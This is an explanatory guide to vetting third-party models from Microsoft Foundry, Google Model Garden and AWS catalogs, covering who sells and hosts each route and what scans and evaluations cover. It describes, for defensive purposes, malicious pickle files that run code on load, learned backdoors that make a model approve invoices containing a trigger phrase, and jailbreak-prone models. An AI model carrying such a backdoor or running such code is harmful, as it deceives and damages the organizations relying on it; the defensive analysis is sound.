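# Relying on cloud model catalogs to vet third-party AI models

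## What a cloud model catalog is and what can go wrong with a model

A model catalog is a list of AI models that a cloud company offers for deployment on its platform. An entry usually gives a description, a licence and a way to start the model with a few clicks or a few lines of code. Most of the models come from outside the cloud company, from commercial laboratories such as Anthropic or Mistral AI, university groups and sometimes individuals. The customer, the organization that deploys the model, doesn't have to find the files, choose the machines or configure the software needed to run the model. Because a large and familiar company lists the model, people who approve its use may take the listing as a sign that somebody has already vetted it.

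Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each run such a catalog. Microsoft's catalog is part of Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, and in November 2026 Microsoft advertised more than 11,000 models in it. Google's catalog, Model Garden, is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which took over the features of Vertex AI in April 2026. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* put Model Garden at over 200 "frontier" models, apparently without counting the open models that Google brings in from elsewhere. AWS offers models through two services. Bedrock mainly provides them through an API (an interface that other software calls over a network) that AWS runs, while SageMaker JumpStart deploys them to endpoints in the customer's own account. A lot of documentation still uses the older names, so anyone reviewing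 a past approval may well find Vertex AI or Azure AI Foundry in the file.

### From the model developer to the customer

Many of the models come from Hugging Face, a public hub where developers publish models for others to download. The hub held over 3 million open models in July 2026. A developer uploads a repository that contains the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), configuration files, a description called a model card and sometimes Python code. Hugging Face counted more than 10,000 of its models in Microsoft's catalog in March 2026. Compared with the catalog's total, that count suggests that the great majority of its entries come from Hugging Face.

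Hugging Face (2026) gives the fullest account of how models enter Foundry. Hugging Face and Microsoft choose candidates from models trending on the Hugging Face hub and from partner and customer requests. They review the licence and inspect the repository for code that would run when the model loads. Microsoft builds the software that serves the model and scans that software for known flaws. The weights are then copied from Hugging Face once, checked against the published model card, and stored in storage that Microsoft manages. Before listing the model, the companies test whether it responds in the expected format and how quickly. They refresh the collection weekly. Managed Compute, the Foundry service that runs these models on rented processors, became generally available in November 2026 (Brady, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

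A deployment loads Microsoft's copy of the weights and needs no connection to Hugging Face, so a later change on the hub should not reach the customer unannounced. A later correction also will not reach the customer until Microsoft takes in a new version.

Google relies more on automation. Google Cloud automatically adds the latest and most popular Hugging Face models to Model Garden and generates a deployment configuration for each. Google has verified the settings of some entries and written detailed model cards for them. For others, software derives the settings from the model's metadata. One entry may therefore have had much more human attention than another. *Expanding support for AI developers on Hugging Face* (Salva, 2025) also announced a gateway that keeps copies of Hugging Face repositories on Google's cloud, mainly to speed up downloads.

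On Bedrock, by contrast, the model developer delivers the model to AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS then makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts and so cannot read customers' prompts or the model's answers. This arrangement does not address any problem already in the model when it was delivered.

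AWS's *Amazon SageMaker JumpStart Foundation Models* distinguishes publicly available models, which AWS "onboards and maintains", from proprietary models that third parties supply. An older AWS post named Hugging Face as a source of the public models and noted that customers cannot view the proprietary models' weights. AWS can also remove models from the catalog, as it did with several on 13 March 2026. It kept existing endpoints running and referred customers to Hugging Face for the open models' licences.

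A customer can deploy a catalog model in one of two forms. With a provider-hosted model, the customer sends requests to an API and someone else runs the weights. With a customer-hosted model, the files load onto machines in the customer's own cloud account, under that account's permissions. If a file contains hostile code, that code runs on the host's machines in the first case and on the customer's in the second.

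### Five things that can go wrong

A *malicious model file* runs an attacker's code when a machine loads it. Suppose a marketing team deploys a free model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative. As the file loads, hidden instructions send the machine's access keys to an outside server. The model then sorts reviews correctly, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Microsoft acknowledges that models can contain hidden malware and compares the danger to that of malware in any other software, open or closed source.

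A *learned backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights and that a trigger sets off. It involves no malicious code. For example, a model that screens invoices for fraud might approve any invoice containing a particular odd phrase. Without the phrase, it performs as well as a model with no backdoor, so it scores well in ordinary tests.

Another problem is the *swapped model*, where different weights appear under a name the customer has already reviewed. Suppose a bank tests a model in March and records its name. In June the account that published the model changes hands, and the new owner uploads different weights. A deployment script that specifies only the name may then fetch a model that nobody at the bank has tested. A well-meaning developer who updates a model in place can also leave customers running a model they haven't reviewed.

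A *vulnerable serving container* has a flaw in the software around the model. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and in a serving container that program loads the weights and answers requests. If the program mishandles a malformed request, an outsider who can reach the endpoint might be able to run commands on the machine, even if nothing is wrong with the weights.

Finally, a model may be *unsafe or unfit for the task* without any tampering or security flaw. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites a Canadian airline whose chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to pay the customer $812.02. A malware scan would not have prevented this, because the problem was the chatbot's answer.

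### Why loading a file can run code

Some model files contain instructions that run when the file is loaded, as well as data. Python, the language developers use to build most models, has a standard format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file. One kind of instruction makes Python look up a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to call a function that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs during loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt, and with the loading program's permissions.

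A safetensors file is much simpler. It opens with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code, though a bug in the loader could still cause problems. Hugging Face says it requires safetensors in the Azure collection to avoid pickle vulnerabilities.

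Safetensors covers only the weights file, but some repositories also include their own Python code, which a loader will run if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. Hugging Face bars such models from the Azure collection unless someone has verified them manually or they come from an organization it has already verified. Google Cloud lets customers deploy models that could execute remote code, but it marks them and recommends a thorough review first.

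The file format also doesn't affect a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is encoded in the model's weights, and converting a pickle file to safetensors preserves those weights exactly. A reviewer can use "safetensors only" in a catalog description to help assess the risk of malicious files, but not to predict how the model will behave.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud providers typically divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, its settings and the software it installs.

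How responsibility is divided between the cloud provider and the customer depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual machine from AWS must patch its operating system. AWS runs the operating system for its storage service, so customers don't have to patch it, but they must still decide who can read the stored files. Microsoft likewise writes that "some responsibilities transfer to Microsoft" as an organization moves to the cloud. This division works reasonably well for ordinary software because it is fairly obvious who is responsible for each component.

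A third-party model from a catalog has no such owner. The cloud provider listed, copied and packaged it, and may run it, but did not train it and may know little more than the customer about the training data. The customer chose the model but did not build it, and cannot open its files if the provider hosts it. The model developer knows the most about it, but is left out when responsibility is divided between the cloud provider and the customer.

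Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI divides an AI system into a platform layer, an application layer and a usage layer, and places the weights in the platform layer. Its training material, *Describe the shared responsibility model*, also counts the AI model as part of the platform. But Microsoft's overview of the catalog classes models from other companies as "Non-Microsoft Products", subject to the terms that accompany them, and leaves the customer responsible for reviewing the model card and selecting an appropriate model. A customer who read only about the layers could reasonably conclude that Microsoft is responsible for securing a model bought as part of a platform service. Microsoft seems to have drawn up the layers with its own services in mind. Its examples of built-in safety systems are the Azure OpenAI Service and Security Copilot, and its description of the layers does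 not mention a separate outside developer.

"Securing the platform" can still leave the organization that deploys a model exposed. Microsoft explains that Azure services do not assume that what runs on Azure is safe, and that Azure already has strong defences against software that attacks Microsoft's infrastructure from inside a customer's machine. Those defences protect Microsoft and its other customers from a bad model. But the model may run alongside the deploying organization's data and with its permissions, so the organization can lose its files even if the platform withstands the attack.

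CoSAI tries to fix the two-way split by giving the model developer its own layer and asking for exactly one accountable party for each activity. On managed platforms, which it says include Bedrock and Vertex AI, the customer remains responsible for evaluating models and choosing vendors. A customer that runs a model on rented infrastructure is also responsible for procurement, licensing, deployment and safety. Whoever serves the model must check its integrity when loading it and stop compromised files from running.

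This framework fits catalogs better than the older scheme, but it is voluntary. CoSAI noted that AWS had not published an AI-specific version of its responsibility model by May 2026, so AWS customers have to work out their responsibilities for AI from general cloud guidance. CoSAI's summary matrix also marks the model layer on rented infrastructure as both customer-owned and provider-managed, which is hard to reconcile with a single accountable party.

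### What "transferring the risk" can mean

An approval document might record that a catalog "transfers the risk" of a third-party model to the cloud provider. This could mean that the provider does some of the vetting work, that the model is less likely to cause harm, or that the provider will pay for losses, and any one of these can be true without the others.

Relying on a catalog to vet models can mean that the cloud provider carries out checks the customer would otherwise have to do. There is good evidence that providers do this work. Reviewing licences, inspecting repositories and patching serving software all take time and skill, and a small organization might never do them. But a provider that runs checks does not necessarily guarantee the result. For example, Google uses Hugging Face's malware scanner to check model repositories daily and removes any that the scanner flags, but it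 does not guarantee that the models are free of malicious code, and it advises customers to run their own security checks before production use.

Whether using a catalog makes harm less likely depends on the threat. Refusing pickle files blocks a well-known way of hiding code in weights, which makes a customer safer if they would otherwise have downloaded files straight from the hub. It does not change the odds of a learned backdoor or help the airline with the unreliable chatbot.

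The claim about money is that the cloud provider compensates the customer, or the people the customer has harmed, when something goes wrong. Scanning a model does not determine whether the provider has to pay. CoSAI says its framework does not assign liability and leaves that to regulation, contracts and governance policy. A provider could check a model carefully and owe nothing if the checks miss something, or it could promise to cover certain legal claims over a model it has barely tested.

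The customer keeps the residual risk after all of this, and its size can differ for each of the five threats. For the invoice-screening model, the cloud provider might have inspected the file for hostile code, and so made an infected file less likely, without promising to pay if the model approves a fraudulent invoice. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the customer had transferred the risk to the provider.

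## Finding out who sells and who hosts the model

A review of a catalog model should begin by establishing who sells the model and whose machines run its weights. The customer accepts the seller's terms and usually calls the seller when something breaks. The host handles the customer's prompts, and any hostile code in a model file would run on the host's machines. The seller and the host may be different companies. For example, Anthropic sells its Claude models on Bedrock, but AWS keeps and runs the copies that answer requests.

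An approval record should therefore include the route as well as the model, as in "Claude through Foundry, hosted on Azure", so that a colleague can check it a year later. "Claude, from Microsoft" is too vague to check and names the wrong seller.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sorts its catalog into two categories by seller. It hosts and sells "models sold directly by Azure" under its own Product Terms. It has evaluated these models and provides support for them. The rest are "models from partners and community", which outside companies, research labs and individual contributors supply and normally support. For example, Microsoft refers customers who have trouble with a Hugging Face model to Hugging Face's forum or support desk.

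In April 2026 Microsoft described partner and community models as the "vast majority" of a catalog with over 1,900 entries. Microsoft probably counted different things to get the 11,000 it advertised in November, but on either count a randomly chosen entry is very likely one that Microsoft does not sell.

The developer's name doesn't reliably show which category a model is in, because Microsoft lists models from Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft itself in both. Billing is a better clue. Microsoft uses Azure's own meters to bill for the models it sells, while pay-as-you-go models from partners require a subscription through Azure Marketplace, its store for other companies' products. If Marketplace terms appear during deployment, another company is the seller. The absence of those terms is weaker evidence that Microsoft is the seller, because a customer who runs an open model on rented machines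 may pay only for machine time.

Microsoft calls provider hosting serverless deployment and usually bills it by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Customer-hosted models run on managed compute. Foundry loads the weights onto dedicated virtual machines, and the customer pays for the processor hours and manages the infrastructure. The model developer decides which of these options the catalog offers. The older "classic" portal has a "Deployment options" filter to separate them. In the newer portal, the model cards under Discover show the provider and the deployment options, according to Microsoft's *Explore the model catalog*.

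A serverless label does not prove that Microsoft runs the model. Claude is one exception, discussed below. Others are the open models served through Foundry by Fireworks AI, a company that specializes in running other developers' models. *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry*, by Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026), describes these models as "hosted on the Fireworks cloud". Fireworks AI calls itself a "first-party inference provider" inside Foundry, which a hurried reader could mistake for a claim that Microsoft runs the service.

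The Fireworks models have names beginning with "FW-", and in May 2026 they included versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The service was in preview at the time, and Microsoft warned that using it involved sharing data between Microsoft and Fireworks. Microsoft also excluded the service from its EU Data Boundary commitments and said it did not evaluate the models' safety or security.

### Bedrock and JumpStart

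For models that customers reach through Bedrock's own API, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller under each model developer. AWS sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud trained. Anthropic and AI21 Labs sell their own models, and anyone who uses one accepts that company's licence agreement. AWS runs the models in both cases, so a programmer who switches from Claude to Qwen might not notice that the seller has changed.

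Bedrock Marketplace is a separate route, and AWS excludes its listings from the terms above, even when the same model is available both ways. AWS directs customers to the individual listing for the licence. The host can differ too. AWS's *Bring your own endpoint* explains how a customer can create an endpoint in SageMaker AI, the AWS machine-learning service, and register it with Bedrock. AWS checks that the endpoint is compatible and does not allow the customer to change the supplied model files. The customer can then use the model through Bedrock, but the weights run on an endpoint in the customer's own account. Recording only that a model is used "through Bedrock" is therefore too vague for an approval, because it leaves out which terms apply and where the model runs.

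JumpStart also deploys models to the customer's endpoints, and it offers each model under a licence chosen by the model's source. AWS's *Model sources and license agreements* makes the customer responsible for reading that licence before using the model. Customers can't see a proprietary model's weights, even on their own endpoint, but they can find the developer's contact details in the Support tab of the model's AWS Marketplace page.

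Some JumpStart models also require the customer to accept a licence agreement explicitly. In the graphical console, a window displays the text. In code, the customer changes the `accept_eula` setting from false to true. A team that copies a deployment script from a tutorial can easily accept an agreement that nobody in the organization has read, so a reviewer should search existing scripts for that setting.

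### Model Garden

Google Cloud offers a "Model collections" filter that separates models managed by Google, by partners and by the customer. A second filter sorts models by provider. Google sells and runs its own Gemini models. Partner models such as Claude come as a service, with no files for the customer to deploy. Customer-managed models, including open models from Hugging Face, are those the customer deploys to an endpoint. For open models, Google charges for the computing resources the deployment uses.

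The collections filter shows who manages a model, not necessarily who sells it. For a partner model, the customer should look for the seller's name in the model's terms. A self-deployed model runs in the customer's project, even if Google's platform automates the deployment. When Google advertises that the platform "handles model deployment and serving for you", it is describing this automation.

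Loose wording about hosting can mislead a reviewer in the other direction. On Bedrock, at least, AWS owns the accounts that hold the copies of Claude. But InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted the phrase "inference runs in your cloud tenant" from Anthropic's documentation for Bedrock and Vertex AI. Inference is running a model to produce an answer, and a tenant is a customer's own area of a cloud platform, so a reader could conclude that customers host Claude themselves on both platforms.

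### Where a bad model does its damage

When someone else hosts the model, a malicious file encounters the host's defences first, and its code does not start out with access to the customer's storage or internal network. But the machine that loaded the file will later receive the customer's prompts, and any malicious code still there might copy them.

When the customer hosts the model, the endpoint usually has its own permissions. It may need to read model files from storage and write logs, so the customer gives it an identity that allows those actions. The program that loads the model runs under that identity, so hostile code in a model file can do whatever the identity allows.

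The marketing team's free model stole access keys as it loaded. If the team had, for convenience, let the endpoint read all of the company's cloud storage, the hidden code could have copied customer records that had nothing to do with reviews. If the endpoint could read only the folder containing the model, the same code would have found much less to steal. The file and the catalog are identical in both cases, so the difference in damage comes entirely from a setting the customer chose.

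Where a model is hosted makes almost no difference to a learned backdoor. The weights produce the same behaviour on AWS's machines as on the customer's, so the invoice-screening model approves the fraudulent invoice either way. If the customer's software pays approved invoices automatically, the backdoor can exploit that software's permissions even if the model runs in another company's data center. Provider hosting can also make a backdoor harder to investigate, because the customer cannot inspect the weights and can only study the model's answers.

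### Who receives the prompts

In 2025 Microsoft stated that it hosted its AI platform entirely on its own servers, with "no runtime connections to the model providers". It also said that model developers, even close partners such as OpenAI, had no access to the models hosted on Azure. This statement no longer holds for the whole catalog, but an approval from that period may well rely on it.

Claude is the clearest counterexample. Microsoft announced Claude's general availability in Foundry on 29 June 2026, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported. Microsoft said in the announcement that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". A data processor is a company that handles personal data on another organization's behalf. Anthropic's own data processing addendum and commercial terms apply.

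Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options as of November 2026. Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts in both, using Azure's infrastructure in one and its own in the other. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are available either way, while the more powerful Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft's product page is therefore too broad when it describes serverless models as "hosted on Azure" and gives Claude as an example.

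Each Claude model appears only once in the Foundry catalog, whichever hosting options it has, so a reviewer has to check the deployment to see who hosts it. Azure is the default when both Azure and Anthropic hosting are available. Under "Custom settings", the choice is in a dropdown menu labelled "Model version", where someone who thinks they are only selecting a release could easily miss it. Some features, such as code execution and file uploads through the Files API, work only with Anthropic hosting, so a team that wants one of them may have a reason to change hosts after approval.

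With Azure hosting, Anthropic uses Azure to store any prompts and answers it retains, including content that its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review. Usage figures, safety scores and other operational data that don't contain prompts go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. InfoQ reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure, so Anthropic's newer description is more reassuring about where that content is stored, but Anthropic can still read flagged prompts.

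Where a model runs can also affect whether a company approves it. In July, InfoQ reported that an endpoint in Sweden might send requests to machines elsewhere, including the United States, because the deployment type was global. It quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. In November, Anthropic still listed only two deployment options, global and a US data zone.

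Microsoft still makes the 2025 promise, but in narrower forms. It promises that the models it sells directly do not interact with services run by their developers. *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the classic portal, makes a similar promise for serverless deployments that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft processes the prompts and answers and does not share them with the model developer. But it may give the developer the customer's contact details and usage volume so that the developer can get in touch.

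Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock cast some doubt on AWS's assurance that model developers cannot see prompts. Under these terms, Anthropic's data processing addendum covers data submitted through the service, and Anthropic may not train models on customers' content. However, the addendum clause does not show that AWS actually sends prompts to Anthropic, because much of the text reads like a general Anthropic contract, with references to Anthropic API keys.

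This question matters more for the most powerful models because of a newer data-retention rule. Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 since 9 June 2026, according to a guide to Claude's data retention from the vendor IntuitionLabs. The rule applies on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry, even to customers with a zero-retention agreement, but the company that processes the retained data varies by platform. AWS could keep the data without sharing any of it with Anthropic. Before approving one of these models, or a successor, a customer should get written confirmation from the cloud provider of who stores the prompts and who can read them.

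### One Qwen model by three AWS routes

Suppose a company wants to use Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to summarize complaints. It finds the model through Bedrock's API, in Bedrock Marketplace and in JumpStart. (Listings change and can differ by region, so a real customer would need to check all three.)

If the company chooses Bedrock's API, AWS is both seller and host. The AWS Service Terms and the licence in Alibaba's Hugging Face repository both apply, and AWS classes the model as "Third-Party Content". A malicious file would run on AWS's machines. The company never handles the weights and has no endpoint of its own to configure.

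The terms for the Bedrock API version of a model do not apply to the Bedrock Marketplace version, so the company has to find the seller and licence in the listing. It can run the model on a SageMaker endpoint in its own account and register that endpoint with Bedrock. Its staff may still call this "Qwen on Bedrock", but a malicious file would now run with that endpoint's permissions.

JumpStart deploys the model to the same kind of endpoint without the Bedrock registration. Alibaba's licence applies, and the company deploying the model is responsible for checking that the licence permits the intended use. The model may have no seller in the ordinary sense, because the company takes open weights under a licence and pays AWS for the machines.

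Alibaba trained the model but does not run it on any of these routes. A backdoor trained into the weights, by Alibaba or anyone else, would be present in all three deployments if they used the same weights. If a colleague chose a "Qwen" model served by Fireworks in Foundry, that would add another host, which an approval for Qwen on Bedrock would not cover.

### The routes side by side

The following table lists the main routes as of late 2026. "Customer's account" means a malicious file would run with the permissions of the customer's endpoint.

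| Route | Seller | Who runs the weights, and where | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry: sold directly by Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, on Azure | Model card; Azure's own meters on the bill |
| Foundry: partner model, serverless | Usually the model developer, through Azure Marketplace | Usually Microsoft, on Azure | Deployment options; Marketplace terms |
| Foundry: partner or community model, managed compute | Model developer, or an open licence with no sale | Customer's account | Deployment options; License tab |
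| Foundry: Claude, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, through Azure Marketplace | Anthropic, on Azure | "Model version" in the deployment settings |
| Foundry: Claude, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, through Azure Marketplace | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | "Model version" in the deployment settings |
| Foundry: open models through Fireworks | Billed through Azure; check the offer terms for the seller | Fireworks AI | "FW-" at the start of the model's name |
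| Bedrock API: sold by AWS, such as Qwen | AWS | AWS | AWS's list of third-party model terms |
| Bedrock API: sold by the developer, such as Claude | Model developer | AWS | AWS's list of third-party model terms |
| Bedrock Marketplace, with a registered endpoint | Named in the listing | Customer's account | Marketplace listing; SageMaker endpoints |
| JumpStart: open model | Often no sale; the source's licence applies | Customer's account | Model's licence; SageMaker endpoints |
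| JumpStart: proprietary model | Model developer | Customer's account, with weights the customer cannot view | AWS Marketplace page, including its Support tab |
| Model Garden: Google's own models | Google | Google | "Model collections" filter |
| Model Garden: partner model as a service | Check the model's terms | Not the customer; check the model's terms for the operator | "Model collections" filter; model card |
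| Model Garden: self-deployed, including Hugging Face models | Often no sale; the model's licence applies | Customer's account | "Model collections" filter; endpoints in the customer's project |

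## Reading what the cloud provider says it checked

Microsoft, Google and AWS each publish statements on how they check the models in their catalogs. Most of these statements cover only some of the models, or only the software that runs them, and people tend to leave out those limits when they copy a sentence into an approval. A reviewer who knows who sells and hosts a model can usually work out which statements apply to it. The dates of the statements also matter, because Microsoft made some of its most detailed ones before it added thousands of models in May 2025.

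### Microsoft's four checks

Microsoft gave its fullest account of its security checks in March 2025. It listed four things that it does to some models before releasing them:

- malware analysis, which looks for malicious code embedded in the model
- vulnerability assessment, which looks for publicly listed flaws and for "zero-day" flaws, meaning ones that have no fix yet
- backdoor detection, which looks for evidence of supply chain attacks and for backdoors "such as arbitrary code execution and network calls"
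- model integrity, which examines the model's layers and tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold the weights) for tampering or corruption.

Backdoor detection is the easiest of these checks to misread. Microsoft's two examples, running code and calling a network, are things that a program does. The learned backdoor in the invoice-screening model only makes it approve an invoice that it should have rejected. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the check looks for this kind of behaviour, so the approval record should read "checked for backdoors in code", not just "checked for backdoors".

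The integrity check is also narrower than its name suggests. Microsoft describes examining the model's internal parts but does not mention comparing the file with the one the developer released, which is the check a customer worried about a swapped model would want.

Microsoft runs the four checks on its "highest-visibility models". It did not define that phrase or say how many models it covers. The catalog held about 1,800 models at the time and has grown a great deal since. A reviewer should assume that Microsoft has not scanned a model unless its model card is marked as scanned. Customers don't have to do anything to get the scan. Microsoft also said that it continues to monitor for changes that might affect a model's trustworthiness, but it did not say how often it does so or how it would tell customers.

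Even a Microsoft employee found a missing scan mark hard to interpret. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025) asked on Microsoft's public question forum about all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, whose card had no scan mark. Ng asked whether that made the model unsafe, whether Microsoft ran any other checks, and whether Azure would download the model's files from their original source at deployment. A missing mark means only that the card offers no evidence of this scan, so the reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere.

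### HiddenLayer, the company behind the scanner

The scanner is almost certainly Model Scanner from HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. HiddenLayer (2024) announced in May of that year that Microsoft would use Model Scanner on third-party and open-source models in a collection that Azure AI curates. Microsoft did not name HiddenLayer in 2025, but it listed the same four checks as HiddenLayer's announcement, in almost the same words.

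HiddenLayer says the scanner uses static analysis, which means it automatically inspects model files without running the model. HiddenLayer's list of risks includes network requests, files hidden inside the model, access to local files, Python modules that can run any code, and compressed files that expand enough to crash a machine. The marketing team's free model, which sent access keys to an outside server as it loaded, is the kind of file such a scanner is meant to catch.

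Not every model in the catalog went through it. Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president who co-wrote Microsoft's own announcement in May 2024, named three classes of model that the scanner left out:

- models that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data
- models imported directly from Hugging Face
- proprietary models offered as a service, such as those in the Azure OpenAI Service.

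Microsoft may have changed these exclusions since, but a reviewer should check before assuming so. Fine-tuning produces new weights, so a mark on the original model doesn't carry over to the customer's version. The Hugging Face exclusion may also explain why Ng's model had no mark, because its catalog address was in a registry called "HuggingFace".

HiddenLayer and Microsoft describe the mark differently. In its 2024 announcement, HiddenLayer promised verification that models were "free from cybersecurity vulnerabilities, malware, and other signs of tampering". Microsoft conceded in 2025 that no scan can detect all malicious action. Microsoft's description is safer to use in an approval. The mark shows that someone scanned the model and that Microsoft then listed it.

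HiddenLayer also has M12, Microsoft's venture fund, as an investor. An organization whose policy requires an independent assessment will need to decide whether HiddenLayer's qualifies, though the investment is no reason to distrust its results.

Microsoft also offers customers a scanner that is separate from the catalog scan. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a service that checks custom models in a customer's Azure Machine Learning workspaces and registries for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets. The service runs once a week, cannot scan files larger than 10 GB, and doesn't support workspaces or registries that use a private link. It could help with the fine-tuned models that HiddenLayer did not scan. But the customer has to turn it on, so its results are evidence of the customer's vetting, not Microsoft's.

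### The extra review of DeepSeek R1

Microsoft gave DeepSeek R1 more attention than the four checks require. This reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew intense public interest when it appeared in January 2025. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* reported red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, along with automated assessments of the model's behaviour and "extensive security reviews". In March, Microsoft added that teams of experts had examined the source code and probed the system as an attacker would.

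The expert review of R1 is the strongest vetting that Microsoft describes for any outside model, but the model card did not show it. Microsoft said it had wanted to finish the review before the catalog could display it. A customer looking at the card in 2025 could see whether R1 had passed the ordinary scan, but had to find a blog post to learn about the expert review. Microsoft did not describe the experts' findings in any of its announcements.

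In another post from early 2025, Microsoft wrote that R1 had undergone red teaming and safety evaluations "similar to other models provided in Azure AI Foundry". The March post presents the expert review as something extra for "especially high-visibility" models, so it does not support the conclusion a reader could easily draw from this sentence, that every model in the catalog gets the same treatment. Where a general sentence and a specific one conflict like this, an approval should rely on the specific one.

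A review of one version also shouldn't count as a review of the next. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Moneypenny (2025) announced a successor to R1 in June that Microsoft hosts and sells. She wrote that it had undergone Azure's safety evaluations and "automated security reviews", but didn't mention experts taking the software apart. She also warned that researchers had found that it scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and about the same as the original R1. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) Microsoft listed the model anyway, with advice to use content filters and run independent tests, so "Evaluated by Microsoft" doesn't mean that a model did well.

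### Why a scanned model can still be "not evaluated"

In its transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, using its Responsible AI standards. All other models, including Claude and open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Microsoft tells customers to conduct their own risk and safety evaluations in either case.

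This can be reconciled with Microsoft's use of HiddenLayer to scan open models from outside developers if "evaluated" refers to a responsible-AI evaluation. That kind of evaluation involves running the model and judging what it writes, whereas a security scan inspects the model's files.

Microsoft's note does not set out how it evaluates the models it sells, but it does describe a tool that customers can use for similar work. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o generates hostile prompts and sends them to the customer's application. A second GPT-4o model then labels the answers for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content, and for security problems such as jailbreaks. The tool can also check for protected material such as song lyrics. For each content risk, the customer gets a defect rate:

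defect rate = answers above a chosen severity threshold ÷ all answers in the test set

For example, if 30 of 1,000 answers exceed the threshold for violent content, the defect rate is 3%. A customer that sets a stricter threshold will get a higher rate from the same answers.

This kind of test might reveal that a customer-service model is easy to provoke into abusive replies, which a file scan would not show. It would probably miss a file that steals access keys as it loads, because the model's answers would look normal. It also wouldn't show whether the airline's chatbot described the bereavement fare policy correctly. The approver has to know which kind of check was done before deciding which risk it reduces.

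Microsoft acknowledges that the tool works best in English and that its tests for hateful content cover some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity and nationality but not, for example, religion or disability. Microsoft compared the automated labels with people's labels on 500 English texts and 500 image-related samples for each risk. The labels matched closely for sexual and self-harm content, but less closely for violence and for hate and unfairness. A good result in English may not hold for a chatbot that will answer in Portuguese.

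Many catalog models fall outside both of Microsoft's processes. Microsoft has not evaluated Claude, for example, and in 2024 HiddenLayer was not scanning proprietary models offered as a service, the class that includes Claude. An organization that approves Claude through Foundry is therefore relying mainly on Anthropic's own testing. Microsoft says partner and community models are "typically validated by providers themselves", so some may not be.

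Customers who use a model that Microsoft sells also get documentation of its risks and limitations, and Microsoft mentions extensive performance benchmarking for these models. Microsoft doesn't say in either description that it runs the four security checks on all of them, so the reviewer should still look for the mark.

### The scans that Hugging Face runs

Microsoft and Google both rely on Hugging Face to scan the models they take from its hub. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that a malware scanner checks every file in a repository each time somebody commits a change. In July 2026 its security documentation also listed scanners for pickle files and for secrets (passwords or access keys that a developer has left in a repository), and two outside scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog.

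The basic malware scanner is ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Cisco maintains. Hugging Face had used it for some years before Cisco updated it to recognize dangerous code in common model formats, including files ending in .pt and .pkl. For pickle files, Hugging Face has its own tool, picklescan. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, when JFrog's scanner finds code in a model, it also analyzes what the code does, because code in a model file is not always malicious and flagging all of it would produce many false alarms.

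In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many scanners. According to VirusTotal (2025), a user looking at a file on the hub can see the verdict and follow a link to a public report.

A file with no "ok" or "infected" badge has not necessarily passed. Hugging Face says the scan may be waiting to start, may still be running, or may have failed with an error. When a scanner finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. A cloud catalog's own rules determine whether anyone can still deploy the model from that catalog.

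Those rules are fairly strict for Foundry. When Microsoft added more than 10,000 Hugging Face models in May 2025, it said that Hugging Face had scanned all of them (Microsoft, 2025). Hugging Face said that models had to pass its security tests, including those from Protect AI and JFrog, to be added. Hugging Face's *Features & Benefits* also lists ClamAV and picklescan. So there is some evidence that an ordinary Hugging Face model in Foundry has been scanned, even if it has no mark from HiddenLayer. But that evidence comes from Hugging Face, so it would be wrong to write "scanned by Microsoft" in an approval.

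Hugging Face's July 2026 account is less specific about the weights. Hugging Face describes every model in the collection as "security-screened" but does not name a scanner or say which company runs it. Microsoft's copy of the weights is validated against the published model card, but a model card is a description, and Hugging Face does not say whether the validation includes an exact comparison of the files.

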